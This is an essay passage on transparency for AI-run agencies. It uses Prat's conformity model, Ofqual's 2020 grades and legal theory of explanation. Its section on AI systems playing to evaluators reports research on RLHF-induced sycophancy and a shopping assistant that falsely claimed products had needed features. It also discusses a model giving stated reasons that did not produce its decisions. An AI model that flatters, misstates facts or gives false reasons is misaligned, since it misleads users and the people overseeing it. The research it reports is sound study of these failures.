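| Ordinary, fraudulent claim | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary, honest claim | 100 | 100 |

In the first case, the head of the agency learns only whether each decision was right. If investigators follow their evidence, they are right in 500 of the 800 cases, or 5/8. Able investigators made 300 of those 500 correct decisions, so a success raises the head's belief that an investigator is able from 1/2 to 3/5. They made only 100 of the 300 mistakes, so a failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's paper prints 2/5, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and the argument works with either.) An investigator who wants to look able should therefore follow the evidence, because that gives the best chance of being right.

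Now suppose the head also sees what the investigator decided. If investigators still followed their evidence, the head would reason as follows:

- An investigator who calls fraud and is right is able with probability 2/3.
- An investigator who calls fraud and is wrong is able with probability 1/2.
- An investigator who calls a claim honest and is right is able with probability 1/2.
- An investigator who calls a claim honest and is wrong is certainly not able, because able investigators never miss fraud.

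Consider an investigator whose evidence points to honesty. The table shows that 100 of 300 such claims are fraudulent, so the chance of fraud is 1/3. Calling the claim honest gives an expected reputation of (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/3. Calling it fraudulent gives (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. The investigator does better by calling fraud against the evidence, and so does every colleague in the same position. Once they all call every claim fraudulent, they are right in 400 cases out of 800, or 1/2. (They could also settle on calling every claim honest, with the same success rate.)

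The chance that the agency decides correctly falls from 5/8 to 1/2. The agency also stops learning which investigators are able, because able and ordinary investigators now make identical decisions, and the head's belief that an investigator is able stays at 1/2 whatever happens. Prat calls the first a loss of discipline and the second a loss of sorting.

These losses occur only when ability shows up mostly in one kind of case. Suppose able investigators could also recognise honest claims. Prat shows that, with the other numbers unchanged, investigators can go back to following their evidence once able ones wrongly call no more than a quarter of honest claims fraudulent. When fraud and honesty are equally likely, and evidence of fraud is the better sign of ability, the condition is

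D(honest) / D(fraud) ≥ h / f.

Here D is the able investigators' lead over ordinary ones, in percentage points, at recognising each kind of claim. The average investigator's evidence points to fraud in a share h of honest claims and a share f of fraudulent ones. In the original example the left side is 0 and the right side is 2/3, so the condition fails. When able investigators get three-quarters of honest claims right, both sides are 1/2 and the condition just holds. If it holds, the head can see each decision without changing anyone's behaviour, and learns more about which investigators are able. If it fails, the head should promise not to look. That promise is hard to keep, because the head would learn most from looking in the cases where looking does the most damage.

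Prat's 2004 draft of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* describes a fund manager choosing between large, established companies and small technology firms. If skill matters more in judging the technology firms, investors who can see the portfolio will think better of a manager who buys them, so the manager may buy them even when the evidence is against it. Conformity here means doing what people expect of an able expert, which may be the bolder choice.

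The evidence from real funds is thin. Prat cites a 1992 comparison by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, in which the share portfolios of US pension funds did worse than those of mutual funds. Pension-fund investors hear managers explain their strategies, while mutual-fund investors mostly look at yearly returns, so the finding fits the theory. But the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways that might explain the gap.

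### Seeing actions and consequences together

Prat also considers a principal who sees actions and consequences only some of the time. If the principal learns the consequences more often, the limit on how often it can observe actions without causing conformity rises or stays the same. An investigator who reports fraud when the evidence points the other way will probably be wrong, but the error matters to the investigator only if someone finds out.

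In the fraud example, the limit is 2c/(6 + c), where c is the chance that the head learns whether a decision was right. If the head always learns this, it can inspect two in every seven decisions, chosen at random, and investigators will still follow their evidence. If the head learns it half the time, the limit is two in thirteen. If the head never learns it, any inspection gives investigators a reason to conform. Voters are close to the last case when a government reforms a health system, because they can read the main provisions immediately but must wait years to see the effects.

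Prat's model treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) allows one to be worse than the other, and finds that seeing the consequences can then do harm too. An expert who will look foolish when wrong tends to choose whatever is most likely to be right. Suppose that under an agency's mandate a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, so the agency should pay anyone whose chance of qualifying is above 20 per cent. It should then pay a claimant with a 40 per cent chance, but a refusal will prove correct 60 per cent of the time, so an expert who wants to be right will refuse. An account of results should therefore add up the harm from each kind of error, using the mandate's ratio, and not just report the share of correct decisions.

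Fox and Van Weelden also find that when the principal already has a strong belief about the state of the world, it does best to see only the action or only the consequences. Fox's *Government transparency and policymaking* studies voters who know less than a lawmaker about which policy is appropriate and worry that the lawmaker is an ideologue. It finds that making policy choices easier to identify can have bad effects here too, so the problem isn't limited to experts who want to look clever.

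Requiring a reason for each action could solve the problem or make it worse. If the reason accurately disclosed the investigator's evidence, alleging fraud when the evidence pointed the other way would no longer impress anyone. A reason the investigator can make up wouldn't have this effect, and would give the investigator another chance to sound competent. Even sincere experts may struggle to explain their reasoning. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that much of an expert's actual reasoning is inaccessible to the non-experts who ask for it.

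### Whether AI systems play to their evaluators

Prat's mechanism may apply to AI systems even though they have no careers to protect, because it may need only a process that favours whatever evaluators mistake for ability. Training moves a model towards answers that raters prefer. Procurement panels choose the system that impresses them, and officials renew the contract if it keeps impressing them. A system that followed its evidence but failed to impress evaluators could be passed over at each stage, even if nobody intended that.

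The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this training increases agreement with false beliefs. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training.

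Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time before training, β is 1, and every agreeing answer earns 1 point more than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model then agrees about 40 per cent of the time. If corrections earn the extra point instead, agreement falls to about 8 per cent, so the raters' preferences determine whether agreement rises or falls. Training changes a model much less if it is already nearly certain to correct the user. With the extra point for agreement, a model that agreed 1 per cent of the time would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time after training.

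Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as a wrong answer that the user says they are unsure about. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, considering more answers increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on approval can therefore produce flattery, and does so where raters reward it.

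Finished models do flatter users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegality. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so a supplier that tracks satisfaction has a reason to keep the flattery. Complaints can give it a reason to reduce the flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). In October 2026, *Why do large language models agree with users* (Sandle, 2026) still described flattery as a weakness of many of the most sophisticated models.

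Prat describes acting as an able expert would, which is not quite the same as flattery, or agreeing with someone. Research on conventional answers comes a little closer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier work in which raters favoured more conventional responses even when the alternatives were equally correct. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes models that vary their writing less after such training, partly because people prefer familiar text. But some models in the *Mode Collapse* experiments gave more varied answers than the human-written ones they were supposed to match, so this narrowing is not inevitable.

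*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of judging actions against judging consequences. The researchers trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while the customer could not. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution. A larger language model played the customers and raters during training. The researchers then recruited 200 people to use one assistant or the other.

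| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who had just finished talking to the assistants could barely tell them apart, although one assistant left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one case, an assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had a feature the customer needed. The raters who saw outcomes also saw the conversation, so the result supports Prat's claim that information about consequences makes it safer to look at actions. The experiment did not test whether hiding the conversation would have helped further. The models were small by current standards, and the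 customers' needs were simple.

None of these studies examined a public agency, so it is an inference that a system that decides benefit claims would learn to please the officials who evaluate it. The mechanism doesn't depend on the setting, however. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since raters tend to reward agreement with their own mistakes. If they are right, the ministry that commissions a system should not be the only body that grades it.

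AI makes the problem easier in one respect, because a developer chooses exactly what goes into a training reward, whereas an agency head considering a promotion cannot easily forget an unimpressive decision. The developer can record every action and reason but reward only results. This is closer to Holmstrom's setting, where the principal commits to a rule in advance and extra information cannot hurt if the rule leaves it out. The commitment is weaker in procurement and renewal decisions, where people again rely on impressions.

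### Choosing what to ask for

When results arrive soon and are measurable, as with payment errors or fraud checks, a principal should judge the system mainly by its results. Prat's expert makes one decision, but software may decide thousands of similar cases, so a record builds up quickly. In the fraud example, a system that follows its evidence would get about 500 of 800 claims right, and one that conforms would get about 400. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than 30.

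The main difficulty is that many results stay hidden unless someone looks for them. If an agency wrongly refuses a claimant who doesn't appeal, its records will show no error. Independent reviewers therefore need to decide a random sample of cases again, including both refusals and payments.

An agency can judge a system by its results and still require reasons. Prat's expert wants only to look able and cannot do anything improper, whereas a real system might reach a good result unlawfully. People whose claims it refuses also need reasons in order to appeal. The agency could give reasons to claimants, courts and auditors but normally keep them out of the training reward and the scoring of contracts. For those purposes, evaluators would consult reasons only after bad results or in a random sample. This separation won't be perfect, since a minister who reads an embarrassing reason in a newspaper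 will probably take it into account when the contract comes up for renewal.

Releasing reasons later is a weaker remedy. Prat notes that Swedish citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. Waiting lets readers judge a decision alongside the first signs of its effects. But in the fraud example, investigators conform even when the head sees both the decision and its consequence. An investigator who reports fraud when the evidence points the other way gains 4/15 in reputation if the head sees only the decision, and 2/9 if the head sees both.

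When results come too late to rely on, the principal may have only the system's reasons to judge by. It could take years to learn whether a level of home support kept an older person out of residential care, and by then the agency may have replaced the model that set that level. Evaluators who rely on reasons should expect the system to produce the kind they like. As a partial defence, Liang and colleagues suggest showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a rating. The simulation can help even if it contains errors, as long as the system under evaluation cannot influence it.

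A reason can also include a dated prediction of results that someone else can check. For example, an agency that says it raised the evidence standard to reduce fraud could add that it expects confirmed fraud to fall from 4 to 3 per cent of payments by 30 June, and that it sees a 10 per cent chance of more than 50 successful appeals by then. Without such predictions, the reason commits the agency to very little. The legislature can read them when the agency makes the decision and check them in July. In Prat's terms, the prediction makes the principal more likely to see a consequence, which makes it safer for the principal to look at the action.

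The Brier score rewards honesty in predictions stated as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. An investigator whose evidence points away from fraud should put the chance of fraud at 1/3, for an expected score of (1/3 × 4/9) + (2/3 × 1/9), or about 0.22. If the investigator pretended the evidence pointed to fraud and stated 3/5, the expected score would worsen to about 0.29. The difference would probably be clear after a few hundred cases, but not after one. The rule works only if the principal commits to judging by the score and not by how bold the predictions sound.

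An institution that chooses its own predictions will tend to choose safe ones, so the legislature or an auditor should decide at least some of what it must predict. Someone independent should also measure the results, preferably using quantities that the institution cannot easily manipulate. An agency that predicted few successful appeals, for example, could make the prediction come true by making appeals harder to file. Early results can also mislead. A health reform may shorten waiting lists in its first year but leave patients no healthier after five, so the reasons given for it should include predictions for both dates. The agency should have to keep the five-year prediction on record even if it replaces the system that made it.

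## Explaining a single decision, the model or the whole system

A legislature that requires reasons must also decide what they should explain. An agency can explain why a claimant got her answer, how its model works, or why it set up the whole system as it did. Each kind of explanation lets people correct different faults.

Suppose a benefits agency pays claimants who score at least 20 points and refuses a woman who scores 17. She missed 6 points because she did not send a tenancy certificate, 4 because she has no landline and 5 because she lives in a village. With a *counterfactual explanation*, the agency tells her what would have changed the outcome, for instance that she would have scored 23 with the certificate, which she can then send. With *model transparency*, it discloses the inputs, weights and methods behind the score. An expert can then notice the 5 points lost for a rural address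 and ask whether that is a mistake. With a *system-level justification*, the agency defends its goals, its trade-offs and its effects on different groups. If it has begun to refuse 500 more rural claimants because it relies on a database with poor rural records, it has to explain why it accepts that, and a legislator from a farming district can object without understanding the model.

### What one person can do with a counterfactual

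An agency can produce a counterfactual with little effort by changing an input, running the model again and reporting the result. This reveals neither the supplier's trade secrets nor anyone else's data. Counterfactuals are also easy to follow. *When Explaining Is Governing* (Covarrubias, 2025) gives the example of a scholarship applicant who learns that a score of 3.4 instead of 3.2 would have cleared the cutoff.

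In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk agrees that such advice helps people get what they need, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. The woman in the village could have reversed the decision in three ways, and she hears only about the one the agency's software selects. Software that looks for the smallest sufficient gain in points would pick the landline. She cannot judge whether the advice makes sense, but if she needs the money she will probably follow it. Pamuk imagines parents who want their child back receiving similar advice from a child-protection system, perhaps to quit alcohol or move house.

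A counterfactual also treats the refusal as something for the applicant to fix. Five hundred rural claimants could each receive a correct letter about a missing certificate without anyone learning that the agency had started to refuse more people like them. Pamuk also worries that people who follow the advice make the model more accurate and therefore harder to reform. Whether they do probably depends on which input they change. If everyone installs a landline to gain 4 points, landlines will no longer help predict who qualifies, and the model will become less accurate.

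### Disclosure and the experts who can read it

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output. A model may contain millions of parameters, so reading it directly rarely makes its output interpretable, and specialists use simpler approximations instead. A method called LIME makes many small changes to one case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, takes the difference between one person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Such methods simplify the model, and whoever applies them has some freedom to choose what to emphasise and what to leave obscure.

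Someone who can follow an explanation may still find that it makes no sense. Pamuk borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas between *inscrutable* models, which are too complex to follow, and *nonintuitive* models, which rely on relationships that match nothing people know about the world. If a child-protection model rates a family as high-risk because of its postcode and shopping habits, disclosing those factors makes the model less inscrutable, but the parents still don't know why shopping should matter.

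In 2018, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a broader case against relying on disclosure. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises their argument that people who rely on transparency confuse seeing with knowing, and assume that a system does not change while they examine it. A disclosure can quickly become obsolete if the supplier updates its model every month. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the organisations and staff around the model as well as the model itself. They also point out that disclosure achieves little if citizens cannot sanction anyone.

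Pamuk adds that disclosure gives power to the experts who interpret what is disclosed. These experts often work for the company that built the tool, and officials may depend on them as much as the public does. She still thinks disclosure is better than secrecy, as long as someone can also hold the experts to account.

### Five things an institution can justify

Pamuk lists five things about a decision system that its operators could justify:

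1. why a particular case received the decision it did;
2. why the decision rule or algorithm is a good one;
3. why the system optimises the measure it does;
4. how, and how well, the developers trained the algorithm to optimise that measure;
5. how the system affects society, including relations between groups and who bears its costs.

Counterfactuals help a claimant appeal a particular decision, and model transparency helps an expert find errors in the rule, but neither shows who gains and who loses when a new system replaces an old one. The rest of the list covers choices that people made and their consequences. People can argue about how many wrongful refusals to accept for each wrongful payment avoided, or whether rural claimants should suffer more of the wrongful refusals, without understanding a neural network. The public can therefore judge a system even when nobody can make sense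 of the link between its inputs and outputs. Pamuk would have the officials who buy and run the system justify it to the public, and the designers defend some of their own choices.

One of her cases is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other groups that the US designates as terrorist, and the department revokes the visas of students whose posts show such signs. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. A student might learn from a counterfactual explanation which phrases she should have deleted, but every other foreign student would also learn what not to write. A list of the phrases that the tool weighted heavily might include verses from the Quran, and readers would suspect bias but could not prove it. To justify the whole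 system, the department would have to explain how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used as training examples, how the effects differed by nationality, and how many mistaken revocations it would accept to avoid missing one sympathiser.

Pamuk takes two standards for judging the answers from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *forensic* accountability, someone applies norms that already exist, and it does not matter who asked for the account. In *agent-centred* accountability, an agent answers to a particular principal, who decides what counts as good work. A builder who complies with every building regulation may still lose the job because the client dislikes the kitchen. Pamuk thinks the forensic approach suits agencies that simply apply existing law to individual cases. But a machine-learning system creates new winners and losers, much as a new budget does, so she argues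 that citizens should judge it as they would judge a policy. Justification then becomes one step in the process of debate and consequences that Bovens describes, and people may reject it for partisan reasons.

The visa policy also gives a good reason to keep fixed norms. The students cannot vote in US elections, and a majority of voters might hear a full justification and approve of it. Pamuk accepts that courts should keep hearing rights claims. A judge can also enforce a fixed norm when the legislature is deadlocked. Standards set by the principal are more useful for faults that no law anticipated.

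Pamuk relies on human operators to explain why they chose a goal. In an institution run more fully by AI, officials may have accepted the goal on the advice of another AI system and know little about the alternatives. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring a named official to adopt each goal in writing and list the options they rejected.

### Openness without a public defence in Allegheny County

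When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports a concern about a child, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses machine learning to produce a risk score. The score draws on county records, including those on homelessness, disability, mental health treatment and jail. A call screener considers the score and decides whether to send an investigator, so the screening is at most partly AI-run.

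The county was unusually open about the tool. It published its methods and much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe the screening centre. Pamuk reports that experts still reached different conclusions. The tool's designers found that it had reduced racial bias, and the county's commissioned evaluators found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, but also found that screeners had reduced these disparities because they distrusted the tool's recommendations. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool discriminates against poor families and those with a history in the child-welfare system.

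These findings may be consistent with one another. A study of final decisions includes the screeners' corrections, which a study of the scores alone leaves out. A tool could also treat Black and white families alike while burdening poor families of both races the most. Choosing between these tests requires someone to decide what kind of fairness the county wants, which more data cannot settle.

By Pamuk's account, county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a public forum where the affected families could respond, and the dispute stayed largely among academics. If officials had done so, researchers might still have disagreed about the numbers, but they would have known which ones the county was willing to be judged by. It is less clear whether the families would have gained anything, because Pamuk does not compare Allegheny with a county whose officials did defend their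 choices this way.

### The 2020 A-level grades

Pamuk's British case is better evidence that people can use a system-level account, although the algorithm was a fixed statistical procedure and, as she acknowledges, not machine learning. The case can therefore test what different explanations do for the public, but it cannot show that officials could justify an opaque model equally well.

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. They included A-levels, which English students take at about 18 and universities use to select applicants. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit a grade for every student in every subject and to rank the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) set out the goals of being fair to students whichever school they attended and keeping national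 standards in line with earlier years. Teachers' grades alone would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year.

So the model predicted a distribution of grades for each school, using its past results in the subject and its students' earlier attainment, and exam boards used the rankings to decide who got which grade. For example, if a school had 30 chemistry candidates and the model predicted three grades of A or above, but the teachers had submitted eight, the three highest-ranked students kept theirs and the next five dropped to a B or lower. Where a school had fewer than 15 candidates in a subject, counting past years as well, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model can predict reliably for so few. Students in small classes could therefore keep more of any inflation in their teachers' grades. Private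 schools tend to have smaller classes, and Pamuk reports that good students at large state schools suffered the greatest reductions.

A counterfactual would have been nearly useless to the student who came fourth in chemistry. It would have shown that they needed to come third, but one student can move up only if another moves down. A list of variables would have shown that class size mattered, but not why. An account of the goals and trade-offs would have explained that Ofqual held schools to their past results to prevent grade inflation, and relaxed this for small classes because it could not predict their results.

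Ofqual had a serious argument for standardising grades. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so accepting every teacher's grade would have penalised students whose teachers were cautious. It reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias, and calculated that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) drew a different figure from Ofqual's statistics: the process had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades and raised only 2.26 per cent. The figures are compatible, because most of the lowered grades fell by exactly one, but one grade can cost a student a university place. (Pamuk writes that almost 40 per cent of *students* received lower grades than they expected. The official figure counts grades, about 280,000 of them in England according to YorkMix's *Thousands of A-level results downgraded after exams cancelled*,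 and most students take several subjects.)

Pamuk credits the government's account of its goals and choices with triggering the public outrage. The dates suggest it played a smaller role. The education secretary had told Parliament on 23 March that grades would follow a similar pattern to other years, so the central goal was public for almost five months without forcing a change. Ofqual published its detailed report only on 13 August, the day students received their A-level results (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). That morning the exam boards' joint council headlined its press release *UK standards have been maintained and top grades A*-A rise* (JCQ, 2020). But Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020) was already reporting a survey in which almost half of sixth-form college principals found the grades "much lower" than those they had submitted. Four days later, Ofqual announced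 that students would receive the higher of their teacher's grade and their calculated grade (Ofqual, *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020*).

Since the full justification and the results came out together, nobody can separate their effects cleanly. But students could suspect that something was wrong without the justification, by comparing their grades with what their teachers expected, and colleges could do so by checking their own records. The visible results and the protests therefore probably drove the correction. In the terms of Prat's model, these results were decisions rather than consequences, because nobody will ever know what the students would have scored in an exam. The justification seems to have let people blame the design of the system instead of their own teachers or a clerical error, which may help explain why ministers abandoned the model rather than leaving students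 to appeal one by one.

Most people who deal with an AI-run agency have nothing like a teacher's grade to compare with its decision. A refused claimant doesn't know what another assessor would have decided, or how many people like her the agency has refused. A system-level justification that reports effects on groups could matter more to her than it did to students in 2020, because it may be her only way to learn of a pattern.

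It also isn't clear that Ofqual had drifted. The government had asked it to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, and it largely did. People rejected the mandate itself once they saw what it did to particular students. According to JCQ (2020), education ministers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland chose the higher-grade rule. That rule gave up much of the control over grade inflation and restored the advantage of students with optimistic teachers. System-level reasons can thus help a principal discover mistakes in its own instructions, as well as disobedience by its agent.

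The case only partly supports Pamuk's claim about responsibility. The head of Ofqual and the education department's top civil servant resigned, but the education secretary, whose instructions Ofqual had followed, stayed in office.

### What the law already asks for

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue that US agencies can use machine learning and still meet their existing legal duties to explain themselves. They distinguish *fishbowl transparency*, which lets outsiders see what information the government holds and what it does, from *reasoned transparency*, which requires the government to explain why it acted. US law requires some of both but never total disclosure.

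When a court reviews whether an agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious", the agency would have to justify the outcome its algorithm predicts and the objective it optimises, explain its trade-offs in terms the statute allows, and show that the algorithm performs as intended. For decisions about individuals, Coglianese and Lehr add that the agency should let people check the data it holds on them, disclose how often the algorithm errs, and verify that it ran correctly. The agency would not have to explain intuitively why an input mattered. Coglianese and Lehr compare the algorithm to a thermometer, which a food inspector can rely on after showing that it is accurate and was used properly.

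This covers much of Pamuk's list, including the choice of measure and the quality of the training, so her proposal departs less from existing law than it first appears. It differs more in who judges the answers and how strictly. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), the state of Alaska challenged a federal forecast that the beluga whales of Cook Inlet had a 26 per cent risk of extinction within 100 years, complaining that the agency had not explained why it relied on one of 31 possible models. The court upheld the forecast, partly because nobody had proposed a better method, and did not ask why the model performed well. Coglianese and Lehr expect courts to be similarly deferential in cases about machine learning.

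A judge looking for a clear error does not have to ask whether the public would accept the trade-off. She might well have approved something like the A-level model, whose goals were lawful and whose predictions Ofqual had tested. Coglianese and Lehr might accept this, since they are predicting how US courts would rule and note that good government requires more than legal compliance. Courts do not always accept secrecy, however. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim against their school district because they could not check the secret algorithm that had rated them.

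### Authority, and the person who wants to appeal

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022; final version 2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that good decisions are not enough to justify governing people. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, and any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they do. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to police littering and keeps no record of its choice. He argues that a constable who cannot prove her appointment has no authority over anyone, even though the town did appoint her.

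Pamuk classes Lazar's approach as forensic and says that the A-level algorithm would have passed his tests, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. This conclusion seems hasty, because Lazar also asks whether a system treats like cases alike and whether a small change in the inputs would have reversed the result. Two equally good chemistry students could receive different grades because one was in a class of 30 and the other in a class of six. Lazar also holds that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and he focuses on whole systems, so his position is close to Pamuk's.

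They differ more over what justification can do. Lazar argues that a good justification for a decision doesn't show how the institution reached it or who had the authority to make it. A benefits agency might defend its rural refusals by citing fraud prevention, when the supplier actually chose the database because it was cheap. Justifying the whole system therefore requires a factual record, including who chose the goal and the data. Brauneis and Goodman, in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, likewise want governments to record their objectives and how they validated an algorithm. They think outsiders will not usually need the supplier's secret code.

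Lazar's reply to people who care more about accuracy than explanation also helps in deciding how much explanation to require. A patient may sensibly take a treatment that works for unknown reasons, because trials have tested it and the doctor is trustworthy and shares the patient's interest in recovery. Governments often cannot offer those assurances. If a judge detains a defendant because software predicts rearrest, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. This is another argument for requiring reasons where results are hard to check. A legislature need not require complete transparency, though. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Lazar to treat opacity as a defect in legitimacy, but does not require that the mechanism behind every output be open to inspection.

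An explanation addressed to the whole community does little for a claimant who needs rent money this month. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that individuals have their own claim to reasons. She bases this claim on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence rules, plan around them and contest mistakes or unfairness. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and was rejected for a series of low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants with as little evidence would not have known what to do with it. They would have needed to know the rule and why the employers thought it appropriate.

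Vredenburgh wants reasons for rules as well as for single decisions, and stating a rule in plain words can expose a fault that affects thousands of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people who had received benefits, assumed that they had earned their yearly income evenly. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while they were entitled to benefits. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own case. Pamuk's concern that disclosure mostly empowers experts therefore applies much more to complicated models than to simple rules.

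In complicated cases, Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, a state senator complained that people who received notices of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to call about the missing paper or signature. Advisers who see many such notices can also spot patterns that no single claimant could.

### Which reasons to require

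A legislature can require several kinds of reason at once, because they serve different people. A benefits agency could include the rule and a counterfactual in each refusal letter, preferably showing more than one way to reverse the decision. It could give auditors the technical file, and publish a justification of the whole system at launch and after any trigger event listed in the mandate. Where the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would also rule out any procedure too opaque for people to learn how to comply with it.

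The system-level justification should have to name the groups that lose, with figures. Otherwise an agency could satisfy the duty by announcing that it aims for accuracy and equity, as the designers of the Allegheny tool did, and few people would oppose those aims.

| Kind of reason | Who can use it | Fault it exposes | Fault it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual for one decision | The person affected and her adviser | A missing document or wrong entry in her file | A pattern across many cases, or a badly chosen goal |
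| The model's rule in plain words | People affected, advisers, journalists and legislators | A mistaken assumption that the system applies to everyone, as in Robodebt | Faults in complex models that a short summary leaves out |
| The model's inputs, weights and methods | Auditors, researchers and the supplier's rivals | Coding errors, unsuitable data and suspect inputs | Whether the trade-offs are acceptable, and who chose them |
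| System-level justification | The public, legislators and campaigners | A goal, trade-off or effect on a group that the principal rejects | Errors in single cases, and any gap between the stated goals and what the system really does |

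## Checking that the stated reason produced the decision

Suppose the benefits agency now uses a language model that reads each file, decides the claim and writes the letter. It refuses 400 rural claimants, and every letter gives the same reason, a missing tenancy certificate. The legislature then requires the agency itself to collect the certificates from landlords. But the model was mostly reacting to rural addresses, and it would have refused 280 of the 400 claimants even if they had provided a certificate.

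The reform helps 120 people. Once the agency holds everyone's certificate, no letter can cite a missing one, so refusals on that ground fall to zero. A legislator watching that figure would conclude that the reform had worked. But the other 280 claimants are still refused, and their letters now give some other reason, which may lead the legislature to address a second cause that isn't the real one.

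A stated reason that did not produce the decision still commits the agency in later cases, so a claimant can use it in an appeal. It is much less useful to someone trying to repair a fault, who needs to know what produced the decision.

### What an unchecked statement can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with different aims, when the speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it.

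On the earlier strictness scale of 0 to 100, the right level depends on how much fraud there is, which the agency knows and the legislature does not. The legislature considers every level equally likely to be right. It wants the right level, while the agency always wants 10 points more. If the legislature believed whatever number it heard, an agency that knew the right level was 40 would report 50. But the legislature would expect this and subtract 10, the agency would then add more, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

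The legislature can still believe a vaguer report. Suppose the agency reports only that fraud is "low", meaning that the right level is below 30, or "high", meaning that it is above. The legislature then chooses the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. If the agency knows the right level is exactly 30, it wants 40, which is 25 points from both choices, so the two messages suit it equally. It prefers 15 when the right level is lower than 30 and 65 when it is higher, so it reports truthfully. With these aims, no report with more than two grades is believable. The legislature misses the right level by 14.5 points on average, compared with 25 if it heard nothing and always chose 50.

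The agency is tempted to report "high", so the legislature learns less from that message, which covers 70 points of the scale while "low" covers only 30. How much the agency can credibly convey depends on how far its aims differ from the legislature's. If it wanted only 5 points more than the legislature, it could credibly distinguish three grades. If it wanted 25 points more, its reports would carry no information. When nobody checks the agency, a stock phrase like "insufficient evidence" may therefore be about as much as the legislature can believe.

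A language model can give a wrong reason without anyone intending to mislead. But the institution that chooses the model, writes its instructions and publishes its reasons has aims in this sense, even if the model does not.

Stated reasons are more informative when giving a false one is likely to harm the institution. If a reason cites a specific fact, anyone with access to the files can check it. If it commits the institution to applying the same rule in later cases, a false reason hurts the institution whenever that rule gives results it doesn't want. If an auditor can rerun the system to test the reason, inventing one is risky, provided that a failed test annuls the decision or brings a penalty.

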